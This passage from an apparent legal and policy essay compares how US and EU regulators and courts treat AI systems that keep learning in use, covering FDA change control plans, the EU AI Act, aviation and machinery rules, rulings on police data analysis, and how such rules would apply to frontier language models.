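Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company must apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and with some exceptions, any later change that affects their safety or effectiveness requires a new application.

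Retraining a diagnostic model can easily meet either test, which gives companies a reason to leave their models unchanged. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change through a defined learning process, and proposed reviewing some changes before companies make them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress gave the proposal a legal basis in 2022. In December 2024, MedTech Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked.

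The company submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. The modification protocol sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, and test and release a new version, including the results the version must reach. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests limit the risks.

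Suppose a company sells the model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a bed. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new patients, with the same features and purpose. Under the protocol, the company would test each candidate on recent patients from several hospitals, none of whom it had used for training. It would release the candidate only if its AUC on those patients was at least as high as the current version's and its bed forecast was off by fewer than three beds a day on average. Otherwise, hospitals would keep the old version. The company would record each change that passed and release it without asking the FDA. This lowers the cost of each review, so the company can update more often.

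The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, each tied to its own test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, adding an input such as age, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. A company that departs from its plan will probably need one too, and selling the device in the meantime can lead to seizure or a court order.

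The FDA also says that it will consider plans under which software installs changes by itself, which it equates with "continuous learning". It suggests that companies limit how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. A self-learning device is therefore lawful in principle if the FDA has approved its limits and tests. People examine the update procedure but, unlike with a reviewed update, may never examine a particular set of weights before it affects a patient.

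The August 2025 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* keeps the three parts. It also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The 2024 version recommended telling users on the label when a device has a plan, since an update may change how the device performs or how staff should use it.

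### The risk in a locked model

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, which Boris Babic and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, disputes the assumption that a locked algorithm is the safe choice. A regulator who authorises only the submitted version blocks harmful updates, but also blocks updates that would correct errors that appear when patients or treatments change. Babic and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to prioritise continuous risk monitoring over planning for future changes. Besides drift, they were concerned that a model may give very different results for similar patients, an instability that locking does not fix.

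The hospital studies of drift support the first part of this argument, since a regulator who locked the children's emergency model would have left its worsening bed forecasts uncorrected.

Monitoring is harder to apply everywhere because it works only if someone learns the true outcome in time to act. Hospitals usually do, but passenger units often do not. Monitoring also finds harm after it has begun, whereas testing a new version beforehand can prevent some of it. The two approaches are compatible, and the FDA has moved towards combining them. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, a paper on governing health care AI.

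### Continuing to learn under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is roughly the developer, or whoever puts its name on the system. High-risk systems include many used in policing, border control, hiring and public benefits, as well as some safety components. Before anyone sells or uses one, it needs a *conformity assessment* to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

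Under the EU AI Act, a *substantial modification* triggers a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 excludes changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes a similar exception for automatic adaptation and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require reassessment.

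The Dutch benefits model would probably count as high-risk under the Act today. If the office had described its retraining in advance, the weights could have changed from month to month without a new assessment. But adding an indicator for nationality was an unplanned change with obvious consequences for discrimination, so the Act would have required the office to reassess the model.

But the office would have assessed itself, because for most of the listed uses, including policing and benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Outside assessors are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. "Approved in advance" can therefore mean that the provider approved its own plan, which is a much weaker check than the FDA's.

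The required level of detail is also uncertain. The technical documentation must describe in detail the planned changes and the measures that keep the system compliant, which should rule out a plan stating only that the weights will change as data arrive. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the range of permitted change. The paper also notes that EU medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a company that updates a diagnostic model has to apply two different tests to the same change. The Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared.

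CERRE, a Brussels think tank, draws attention to changes made by people other than the original provider. A hospital or police force that modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may itself become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Such an organisation often cannot test its changes without the original provider's help, so the 2026 amendments require the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

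### The duty to limit feedback loops

Article 15 addresses feedback loops, in which a system learns from the results of its own decisions. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. A police force using a patrol program could meet this duty by assigning some patrols at random or by using the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed.

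The duty is valuable because an ordinary acceptance test can miss a feedback loop if the test cases come from the system's own selections. A committee approving patrol maps would miss it in the same way.

A model that staff retrain once a year on its own selections has the same feedback loop as one that retrains itself every night, but it arguably does not "continue to learn" in the sense of Article 15, so the duty may not apply to it. Article 10 partly covers this case by requiring providers of trained high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

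Finding such bias may require data on ethnicity or health, which EU law generally protects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends an existing permission to process these data for detecting and correcting bias. Under strict conditions, the permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems. It does not mention the passenger data directive, whose own ban on processing such data probably still binds police units.

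### What the 2026 amendments changed

The 2026 regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification, the exception for continued learning or the duty on feedback loops. It mainly changed when they apply. The high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

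Systems on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the main duties as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers other copies of the same model.

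The exemption gives companies a reason to freeze their systems. The Act's preamble treats a "significant change" as essentially the same as a substantial modification. The exception for continued learning covers only changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment, which older systems never had. A self-updating hiring tool could therefore lose its exemption through changes that would be harmless in a newly assessed product, while a frozen competitor keeps its exemption even as it grows less accurate every year. The amendments don't resolve this, but the Commission's guidelines could sensibly do so.

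The monitoring rules became slightly less prescriptive. Providers of high-risk systems must still collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, but the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 instead of imposing a binding one.

These laws do not make self-learning lawful in passenger screening. The AI Act generally permits planned learning in high-risk systems, but a police unit must also obey the passenger data directive as the CJEU interprets it. A unit could retrain a readable model under a written plan and have staff approve each version. If the software installed new weights by itself, people would have reviewed only the range of possible changes, which is not enough on the stricter reading of paragraph 194.

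### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the firmest position against learning in use. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers models that assist or work alongside people, but only if they learn offline, meaning that the developer finishes training before approval and the model is then frozen. The guidance includes no method for certifying a system that keeps learning in flight.

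Manufacturers can still retrain a model on the ground and treat the new version as a design change. A change with an appreciable effect on airworthiness counts as major and needs approval from the agency or, in some cases, from a design organisation it has authorised. Under the concept paper, manufacturers should also record data in service and use them to check that the system remains safe.

Aviation has good reason to be stricter than medicine. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet flying a million hours a year would need a thousand years to fly that many. No acceptance test on recent data can show that an overnight update meets this standard, so engineers rely heavily on analysing a design that stays the same. By contrast, a hospital that tolerates errors in one case out of ten can detect a deterioration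 within weeks.

Most of the AI Act still does not apply to AI regulated under EU aviation law. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in aviation. Those requirements include the duty on feedback loops, which will have little effect while aviation models stay frozen in use.

### Machinery

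The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers products from factory robots to woodworking machines. It allows machines with "self-evolving behaviour" but requires them to stay within physical limits.

If a saw's camera learns to recognise hands and stops the blade when one comes near, machine learning is performing a safety function, so an outside body must assess the system even if the manufacturer follows recognised standards. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the saw's behaviour changes in the intended way. The saw may not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. People must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the saw nor its operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during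 a learning phase.

The test for treating a changed machine as new is narrower than the AI Act's. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes extra protection necessary, such as guards that require altering the safety controls. Software that slowly becomes worse at recognising hands might increase the risk without making extra protection necessary, and the ongoing safety requirements would then have to cover it.

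The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a camera system that learned from a million photographs in the laboratory and was then frozen needs the outside assessment. Requiring the assessment would extend the rule to machine learning in general, while exempting the system would let manufacturers avoid assessment by freezing their models, even though a frozen neural network may also fail to recognise a gloved hand.

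Since the 2026 amendments, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that their practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027, self-evolving machines will therefore be subject to the movement limits and recording duties above for about a year and a half before the added AI requirements apply.

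### The regimes compared

| Regime | Is learning in use allowed? | What needs fresh approval | Who approves changes | What is monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU passenger screening | Not without human intervention or review | No outside approval for each change, but the unit must review its criteria | The police unit, with later inspection by data protection officials | Whether criteria still work and how many innocent people they flag |
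| US medical devices | Yes, within an authorised plan | Significant changes outside the plan, and changes to the plan | The FDA approves the plan; the company approves versions, or software does within set limits | Performance against the plan's tests, and drift where the company monitors it |
| EU high-risk AI | Yes, within planned changes | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the purpose | Often the provider itself; an outside body for many products | Performance after sale, serious incidents and feedback loops |
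| EU aviation | Outside EASA's current guidance | Design changes that appreciably affect airworthiness | EASA or an authorised design organisation | Safety data from service |
| EU machinery | Yes, within the machine's task and movement limits | Unplanned changes that raise risk and require extra protection | An outside body assesses the system first; the manufacturer plans its evolution | Records of safety decisions |

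### Evidence that the plans work

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Public documents described all the recommended elements for 72% of these plans. For the rest, outsiders could not see part of what the FDA had accepted. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers considered the process accessible to both experienced and inexperienced companies and could not identify what was keeping other companies from using it. Some companies may not intend to retrain their models, in which case the low figure does not mean the scheme has failed.

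IMVARIA has published a detailed test of an update made under a plan. Its product Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan, while the second adds another neural network that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

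The new version recognised 37 of the 83 patients and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, while the old one recognised 34 and wrongly flagged 29. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. A difference this small could be due to chance. The plan required only that the new version be no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

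That margin is generous. The estimated gain in recall was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. If the result had been the mirror image, with three fewer patients recognised, the interval would have reached a loss of 9.1, still within the margin. The update might then have failed the plan's other test, which held the new version to the minimum standards set for the original device. Such a minimum is important because a series of updates could otherwise each lose a few points while staying within the margin.

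The study is good evidence that a company can make a limited change under a plan without harming performance on the original test patients. It is weak evidence about drift, because the scans come from collections that ended in 2018 and neither version was tested in a changing hospital. The study also tested a reviewed update, not a device that learns in use. If the company keeps testing new versions on the same 300 patients, one will eventually do well by chance, so later updates need new test cases.

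There are no comparable results for the AI Act because its high-risk rules do not yet apply. For American devices, the most useful missing figures are how many updates companies have made under their plans, how the devices performed afterwards, and how many candidate versions failed the tests. Companies already have to document their changes, so the FDA could ask for much of this without creating a new reporting system. The number of failures would be especially informative because, if no plan has ever stopped an update, the developers may be very careful or the tests may be too easy, and records of rejected versions would help show which.

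## Weighing accuracy against review in the courts and in scholarship

A change plan like the FDA's lets a device learn in use within limits that people have approved. Anyone who defends a complete ban on self-learning therefore has to explain why such a plan would not be enough. Judges and legal scholars have made most of the case for a ban, though seldom in one place. It can be set out as four premises:

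1. The system affects a serious interest of the people it assesses, such as their privacy, liberty or income.
2. If the system learns in use, or nobody can follow how it reaches a result, the people who must review its results cannot do so properly.
3. No milder safeguard would let them.
4. The accuracy lost by requiring fixed, readable criteria matters less than the review those criteria protect.

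If all four premises are true, legislators should require fixed, readable criteria. But the argument combines two mandates, a ban on learning during use and a ban on opacity, and a premise may be true for only one of them.

### Objections and replies

Most flags lead only to a check, and this is the main reason to doubt that a flagged person's interest is serious. German reviewers dismissed 59% of passenger cases in 2025, and many of those travellers probably never knew. Defenders of the mandate can reply that a flag may also lead to a search or an arrest, which innocent people cannot prevent by behaving well. That seems right for police work. But a serious interest calls for careful review of every decision, including one based on an officer's hunch, so it does not in itself favour fixed criteria. On a hospital ward, the patient whom the system misses has the most serious interest.

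Reviewers can do much of their work from stored versions and error counts without reading the system, so learning and opacity do not always defeat review. Opacity does defeat it wherever the law requires reasons, because a table of error rates contains none. An officer's thinking is also hidden, but a judge can question the officer and reject a bad reason. Learning during use defeats review mainly when the agency fails to keep old versions of the system.

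A milder safeguard than a ban on learning is to have people approve each update, or a plan for updates. This works if the approver is independent and somebody learns the true outcomes. Staff took part in retraining the Dutch benefits model, and it still learned from bad examples. Police units often do not learn the outcomes. So whether a milder safeguard is enough depends more on the institution than on the software. Unreviewed learning is hard to defend in a police unit, but this argument does not justify forbidding models that people retrain, test and approve.

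The premise about lost accuracy is the hardest to assess, because agencies have rarely measured the loss. Critics can add that the victims of a missed threat matter as much as the people wrongly flagged. In the airport example, the better model would catch about four more smugglers per million travellers. If each uncaught smuggler does 100,000 euros' worth of harm, the readable model costs society 400,000 euros per million travellers, or 40 cents per traveller. Many people would probably pay that for criteria a judge can examine.

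The hospital example leads to the opposite conclusion, because the better model found ten more endangered patients per 1,000. Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) studied an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the alarm had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. The study was not a randomised trial, so the alarm may not have caused the whole difference. If finding a patient reduced the risk of death by the same amount, using the readable model would lead to about 330 more deaths per million patients, and few people would accept that for the sake of easier review.

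### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program from the American company Palantir. It combined previously separate police databases, including case files that name witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in some 14,000 cases a year. Hesse justified the program partly by the police's failure to connect information about the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders.

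Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Automated data analysis* (2023), held that Hesse's law and a similar one in Hamburg were unconstitutional where they let police analyse data as a precaution against future crimes. The Court requires a stronger justification for a graver intrusion. Police may use far-reaching methods if specific facts point to a danger to a weighty interest such as life, liberty or the security of the state. A statute that allows analysis before that point must itself limit the data and the methods, and expressly rule out self-learning systems.

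The German rule therefore allows police to use self-learning systems once there is an identifiable danger, with special procedural safeguards. The Court did not say which safeguards would be enough, because the complainants had not argued that point in sufficient detail.

The Court considered the intrusion graver when software is self-learning, because such software refines officers' profiles or creates new ones and can move away from what people programmed. Its results then become difficult to check, a point for which the Court cited paragraph 195 of the EU passenger ruling. The Court also saw a danger of discrimination, and of outsiders tampering with software that private companies or foreign states supply. But it recognised that software with fixed rules can also be too complex for users or the people affected to scrutinise. Legislators who permit intrusive methods of that kind must provide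 protection as well.

The Court equates self-learning systems with "artificial intelligence or AI", so the exclusion might cover a model that engineers trained once and then froze. The Court's reasons apply to only some of the systems this would exclude, since a frozen model cannot refine its own profiles.

The German Court treats accuracy mainly as a reason against the software. It says that complex data matching has specific "high error rates" and that legislators may need to provide for state monitoring of the software's performance. It gives no figure there or in the two sentences where it finds the analysis suitable and necessary and accepts that milder means could not produce the same intelligence as effectively. In its passage on self-learning, the Court mentions the advantage of better profiles but doesn't consider whether they would lead police to fewer innocent people.

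One reason is that the Court judged the statutes by everything they allowed. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that they did not intend self-learning, but the Court found that the change made no legal difference. Hamburg had never used the power its statute granted. Judges who review every system a statute would permit have no specific system whose errors they can count.

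### German police laws in 2025 and 2026

The ruling set off a wave of legislation, according to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026). Some of it moved towards allowing self-learning systems. In Berlin, the first draft of a new police law expressly excluded them. The state's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI, 2025) reported that an amendment then allowed them and added safeguards against discriminatory algorithms.

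The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) requires an officer to start each analysis by hand, using search criteria drawn from the facts of a case. Police must exclude case records about uninvolved people, keep the platform off the internet and make the final assessment themselves.

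The law does not expressly exclude self-learning, which may be a problem for one of its three grounds. That ground allows an analysis when specific facts suggest that someone is planning particularly serious crimes. Unlike the neighbouring ground, it does not require that police can foresee what kind of crime will happen and roughly when. If the Constitutional Court decides that this ground requires less than an identifiable danger, that part of the law would probably be unconstitutional because it does not expressly exclude self-learning.

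Another provision lets police train software on personal data. They must keep the procedure traceable, but only as far as technically possible, so the duty is weakest for the models that are hardest to trace. The interior ministry must publish each year how often police used the analysis power, but need not publish how often the results were right. Police must log the people against whom they took further action after an analysis. Following up the logged cases could show how many of these people turned out to be uninvolved.

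The federal government proposed similar powers in May 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) would let the Federal Criminal Police Office combine its data when facts point to a serious crime. The office could weight search criteria by relevance and by how recent they are, and could train software on personal data, "including self-learning systems". The bill's operative provision does not distinguish between training such a system and letting it continue to learn in use.

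The government calls these powers technology-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with a ruling that calls for statutes to limit the methods. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, has criticised Hesse's law for the same openness, saying its terms could allow fundamentally different programs, from simple queries to opaque self-learning systems.

On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal data analysis powers as planned. ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reported that a separate reform of the federal police passed on 25 September, at the second attempt. A Bundestag committee had recommended adding a power to use software that detects dangers in police video.

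The Constitutional Court will probably have to rule on automated data analysis again. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists two pending complaints, one against Hesse's revised law and one against Bavaria's. In February 2026, the Court declined to hear a third, against North Rhine-Westphalia, after the state had rewritten its law. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026), the police law scholar Kristin Pfeffer considers many of the constitutional limits unsettled.

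### A fraud detector, a camera and a risk score

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from many public bodies and pick out people to investigate for fraud. The Hague District Court found that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn by itself. But it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges could not check the government's description, and they noted that the legislation left room for more advanced methods.

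The Hague court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. It did not find SyRI inaccurate, because nobody outside the government could check its accuracy without the model or an account of how officials had validated it. If the government's description of SyRI was true, the system met the CJEU's wording about self-learning but still failed in court because it was secret.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) dealt with accuracy more directly than the other judgments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged police cameras that compared the faces of passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist. A police witness had counted 290 alerts, of which 208 were wrong. For men, 124 of 188 alerts were wrong (66%), and for women, 84 of 102 (82%).

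These figures were not enough to determine whether the software was biased. The police had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody could calculate what share of all the women who walked past were wrongly matched. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential. The judges held that the police had breached their equality duty by never doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Having an officer check each match did not make up for this, since officers also make mistakes.

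The Court of Appeal also found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the police's data protection assessment was deficient. But it rejected the claim that the cameras were disproportionate. It thought that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and that the number of people affected did not give it more weight. The judgment would have been the same whether or not the software learned in use.

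In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a risk score with a secret formula, when sentencing. Eric Loomis, who was rated high-risk, argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without seeing the formula. The court replied that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the score had not decided his sentence.

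The Wisconsin judges relied on studies from elsewhere, including one from New York, although nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin offenders. They required each score to carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that some studies suggest the score may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, and that its makers must keep monitoring and readjusting it as populations change. The court thus treated a score that nobody updates as a danger to defendants. It also accepted sex as an input because this made the score more accurate.

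| Case | Was accuracy measured? | What weighed in favour of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | No figures for errors or for benefits | Preventing serious crime | Parts of both laws unconstitutional |
| SyRI, 2020 | Could not be checked, because the model was secret | Protecting public money | Legislation unlawful |
| Bridges, 2020 | Wrong alerts counted, but no error rate by group | Finding wanted people | Use unlawful, though not disproportionate |
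| Loomis, 2016 | In other places, not in Wisconsin | Better-informed sentencing | Use allowed, with warnings |

### The duty to protect life

In these four judgments, no court treated a legal duty to protect life as a reason to prefer the more accurate system. The German court came closest by treating life as an interest that permits more serious intrusions, but it did not say that the state must use the best available tool.

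States have some legal duties to protect people from private violence, but these are narrow. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. Germany's Constitutional Court recognises a broader duty but leaves the choice of means largely to the government. In 1977 it refused to order the release of prisoners to save Hanns Martin Schleyer, an employers' leader kidnapped by a terrorist group that later murdered him. The US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the constitution generally does not oblige a state to protect people from private violence.

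A victim of a missed threat would also struggle to prove that the mandate was to blame. In the airport example, the readable model misses about 70 of 100 smugglers. If the black box catches everyone the readable model does and about five more, the chance that it would have caught any particular smuggler who got through is only about one in thirteen. People whom a system flags can identify themselves and sue, but the people a mandate harms mostly appear as a difference between two statistics. Litigation is unlikely to count them, so legislators have to do so when they write the law.

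### Four proposed tests

In her 2019 paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The strict version does not apply if the black box is even slightly better. When the AUCs are 0.917 and 0.900, someone still has to decide whether the gap matters. The weaker version may be more useful because it would produce the accuracy comparison that courts have lacked. Neither version addresses models that keep learning in use, since an interpretable model that updates itself every night can satisfy both.

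The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues against a general right to have a person decide. Many complaints about machines, such as bias and hidden reasoning, also apply to people. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the statistical sense, a system is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, so that about 10% of the people it rates at 10% risk turn out to be real cases. Drift destroys calibration, so such a right would often require updates. But calibration alone is a weak standard. A system that gave every traveller the base rate of one in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish smugglers from other travellers.

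Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits within existing American administrative law if officials set its goals and remain responsible for it. Accuracy is already part of the legal question, because courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing that person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a wrong decision along with the value of extra safeguards. Coglianese and Lehr add in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that an agency can usually give adequate reasons by explaining the system's purpose, data and test results, without revealing every model weight. Their approach depends heavily on how closely judges examine those tests, and the judges in *Loomis* accepted studies of other populations.

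Diana-Urania Galetta and Herwig Hofmann start from the EU principle that an authority may act only within its legal powers. In *Evolving AI-Based Automation* (2023), they argue that the legal basis must settle in advance what a system can do. If its capabilities grow beyond that description, the authority no longer has a legal basis for using it. Their approach resembles the German court's demand that the statute limit the methods. It would let legislators authorise planned learning, but it does not require accuracy, so a precise statute could authorise a very inaccurate rule.

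### The same three systems under every test

| Test | Passenger screening | Hospital sepsis alarm | Selection for welfare-fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four premises | Support a ban on unreviewed learning, and probably on opacity | Fail, because approved changes are a milder safeguard and misses can kill | Support a ban on unreviewed learning and on opacity |
| Rudin | No verdict until a unit compares both kinds of model | Hospital can compare them on its own records | Readable model, if it does as well |
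| Huq | Hard for any criteria to pass while outcomes are unknown | Favours regular updates | Misleading if the records of fraud are wrong |
| Coglianese and Lehr | Allowed if the agency has tested it | Allowed if the regulator has good test results | Allowed for selection, with a hearing before benefits end |
| Galetta and Hofmann | Self-learning needs a new legal basis | Allowed within an approved plan | Allowed only if the statute describes the system |

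For passenger screening, most of the disagreement comes from missing data. The four premises support a ban on unreviewed learning because nobody would notice a harmful update, and because reviewed updates lose little accuracy. They do not support requiring people to write the criteria, since a points score fitted to data is just as readable. Under Huq's test, the hand-written patterns police units use today are no better than a learned model, because without outcome data a unit cannot tell what risk a hit represents. Random searches, or complete feedback on existing hits, would help with both Rudin's test and Huq's. They would not satisfy Galetta and Hofmann, because the directive's wording authorises only pre-determined criteria.

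A sepsis alarm is the clearest case against a mandate for fixed criteria. A nurse can examine the patient within minutes, and the hospital soon learns who had sepsis. An alarm seldom takes anything away from the patient, so the American rules on fair procedure would hardly apply, and the important legal decision is the regulator's approval of the device. Freezing the alarm would do more harm than good if the patient population changed.

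The alarm still needs independent testing. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a secret sepsis model from Epic, a large American hospital software supplier, on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all stays. A hospital that checked the model on its own patients would have found this poor performance, even without knowing how the model worked. A law that only required the model to stay fixed would have left the problem in place.

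People checked for welfare fraud often live on the payments at stake. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing before they end welfare payments. Choosing whose file to examine does not require a hearing, but under Coglianese and Lehr's approach, an office that stops payments during the check would have to provide more procedure. A more accurate model sends fewer honest claimants through an investigation. But the savings are usually money rather than lives, so the loss from requiring a readable model is easier to accept than in a hospital.

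Accuracy-based tests can miss officials' errors in judging who did wrong. The Dutch childcare model's "incorrect" examples, for instance, included parents who had merely failed to send a document. A readable model trained on those examples could match a black box's accuracy and pass Rudin's test. It could also be well calibrated, because 60% of the people with a 60% score might really have their benefit reduced. Any of these tests would be safer if people from outside the office first re-examined a random sample of the cases it had marked as incorrect.

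## Fixed criteria and frontier AI models

The passenger, hospital and welfare systems discussed so far each do one job with a known list of inputs. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has no such list. The same weights can translate a letter, write software or judge whether a booking looks suspicious, depending on the text the model receives. If a passenger unit gave such a model each booking record and asked whether to flag the traveller, paragraph 195 of the CJEU's passenger data judgment would probably rule this out, because nobody could follow how the model reached its answer. Whether paragraph 194 would also rule it out depends on which parts of the system count as its criteria.

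### What is fixed and what varies

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to score every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In most products the weights stay the same throughout, but almost everything else can change.

The organisation that deploys the model writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before each conversation. The conversation follows, including any documents users supply. Many assistants also have a *memory*, which saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones. Some can use tools such as a search engine or database, and the results are added to the text. From time to time the developer releases a new version, sometimes under the same name.

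Chance plays a part too. If "flag" has a score of s₁ and "do not flag" a score of s₂, the software picks "flag" with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/T))

where T is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 2.0 and 1.6 and a temperature of 1, the unit would flag the same traveller in about 60% of runs. At a temperature of 0.2 it would be 88%, and close to zero the software always picks the higher score.

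| Part of the system | What changes it | Does the change affect the criteria? | Position under paragraph 194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, while frozen | No | Allowed |
| System prompt | An edit by the unit's staff | Yes | Allowed if staff approve each edit |
| Conversation and documents | Each new case | Arguably, for that case | Disputed |
| Stored memory | The software, after earlier cases | Yes, for later cases | Probably excluded without review |
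| Tools | Changes in the outside source | Sometimes | Depends on what the source supplies |
| Version | The developer | Yes | Human intervention, but not by the unit |
| Random sampling | Chance | No, only the result | Allowed, though it makes review harder |

A web search for current smuggling routes gives the unit a criterion for flagging travellers, whereas a stolen-passport check gives it a fact about one traveller. Whoever writes the web pages can therefore influence whom the unit flags.

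When a developer changes a model between versions, it is unclear whose intervention paragraph 194 requires. If any human intervention is enough, the engineer who changed the model has satisfied it. But nobody at the unit has examined the new criteria, although the Court expects units to review theirs. A unit could largely avoid the problem by using a dated version that the developer promises not to alter, and testing the next one before switching.

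### Is adapting to context a form of learning?

If a prompt contains twenty old bookings, each marked as a smuggler's or not, a language model will judge the next booking partly by the patterns in those examples. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, although the model's weights don't change. The tabular foundation models discussed earlier work the same way.

Such a system is arguably self-learning, because the ban covers changes in "the weighting of those criteria" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023), meaning how much each criterion counts towards the result. In a language model, that weighting depends on the prompt as well as the neural network's weights. If new examples in the prompt make cash payment count for more, the weighting has changed even though the model's file has not.

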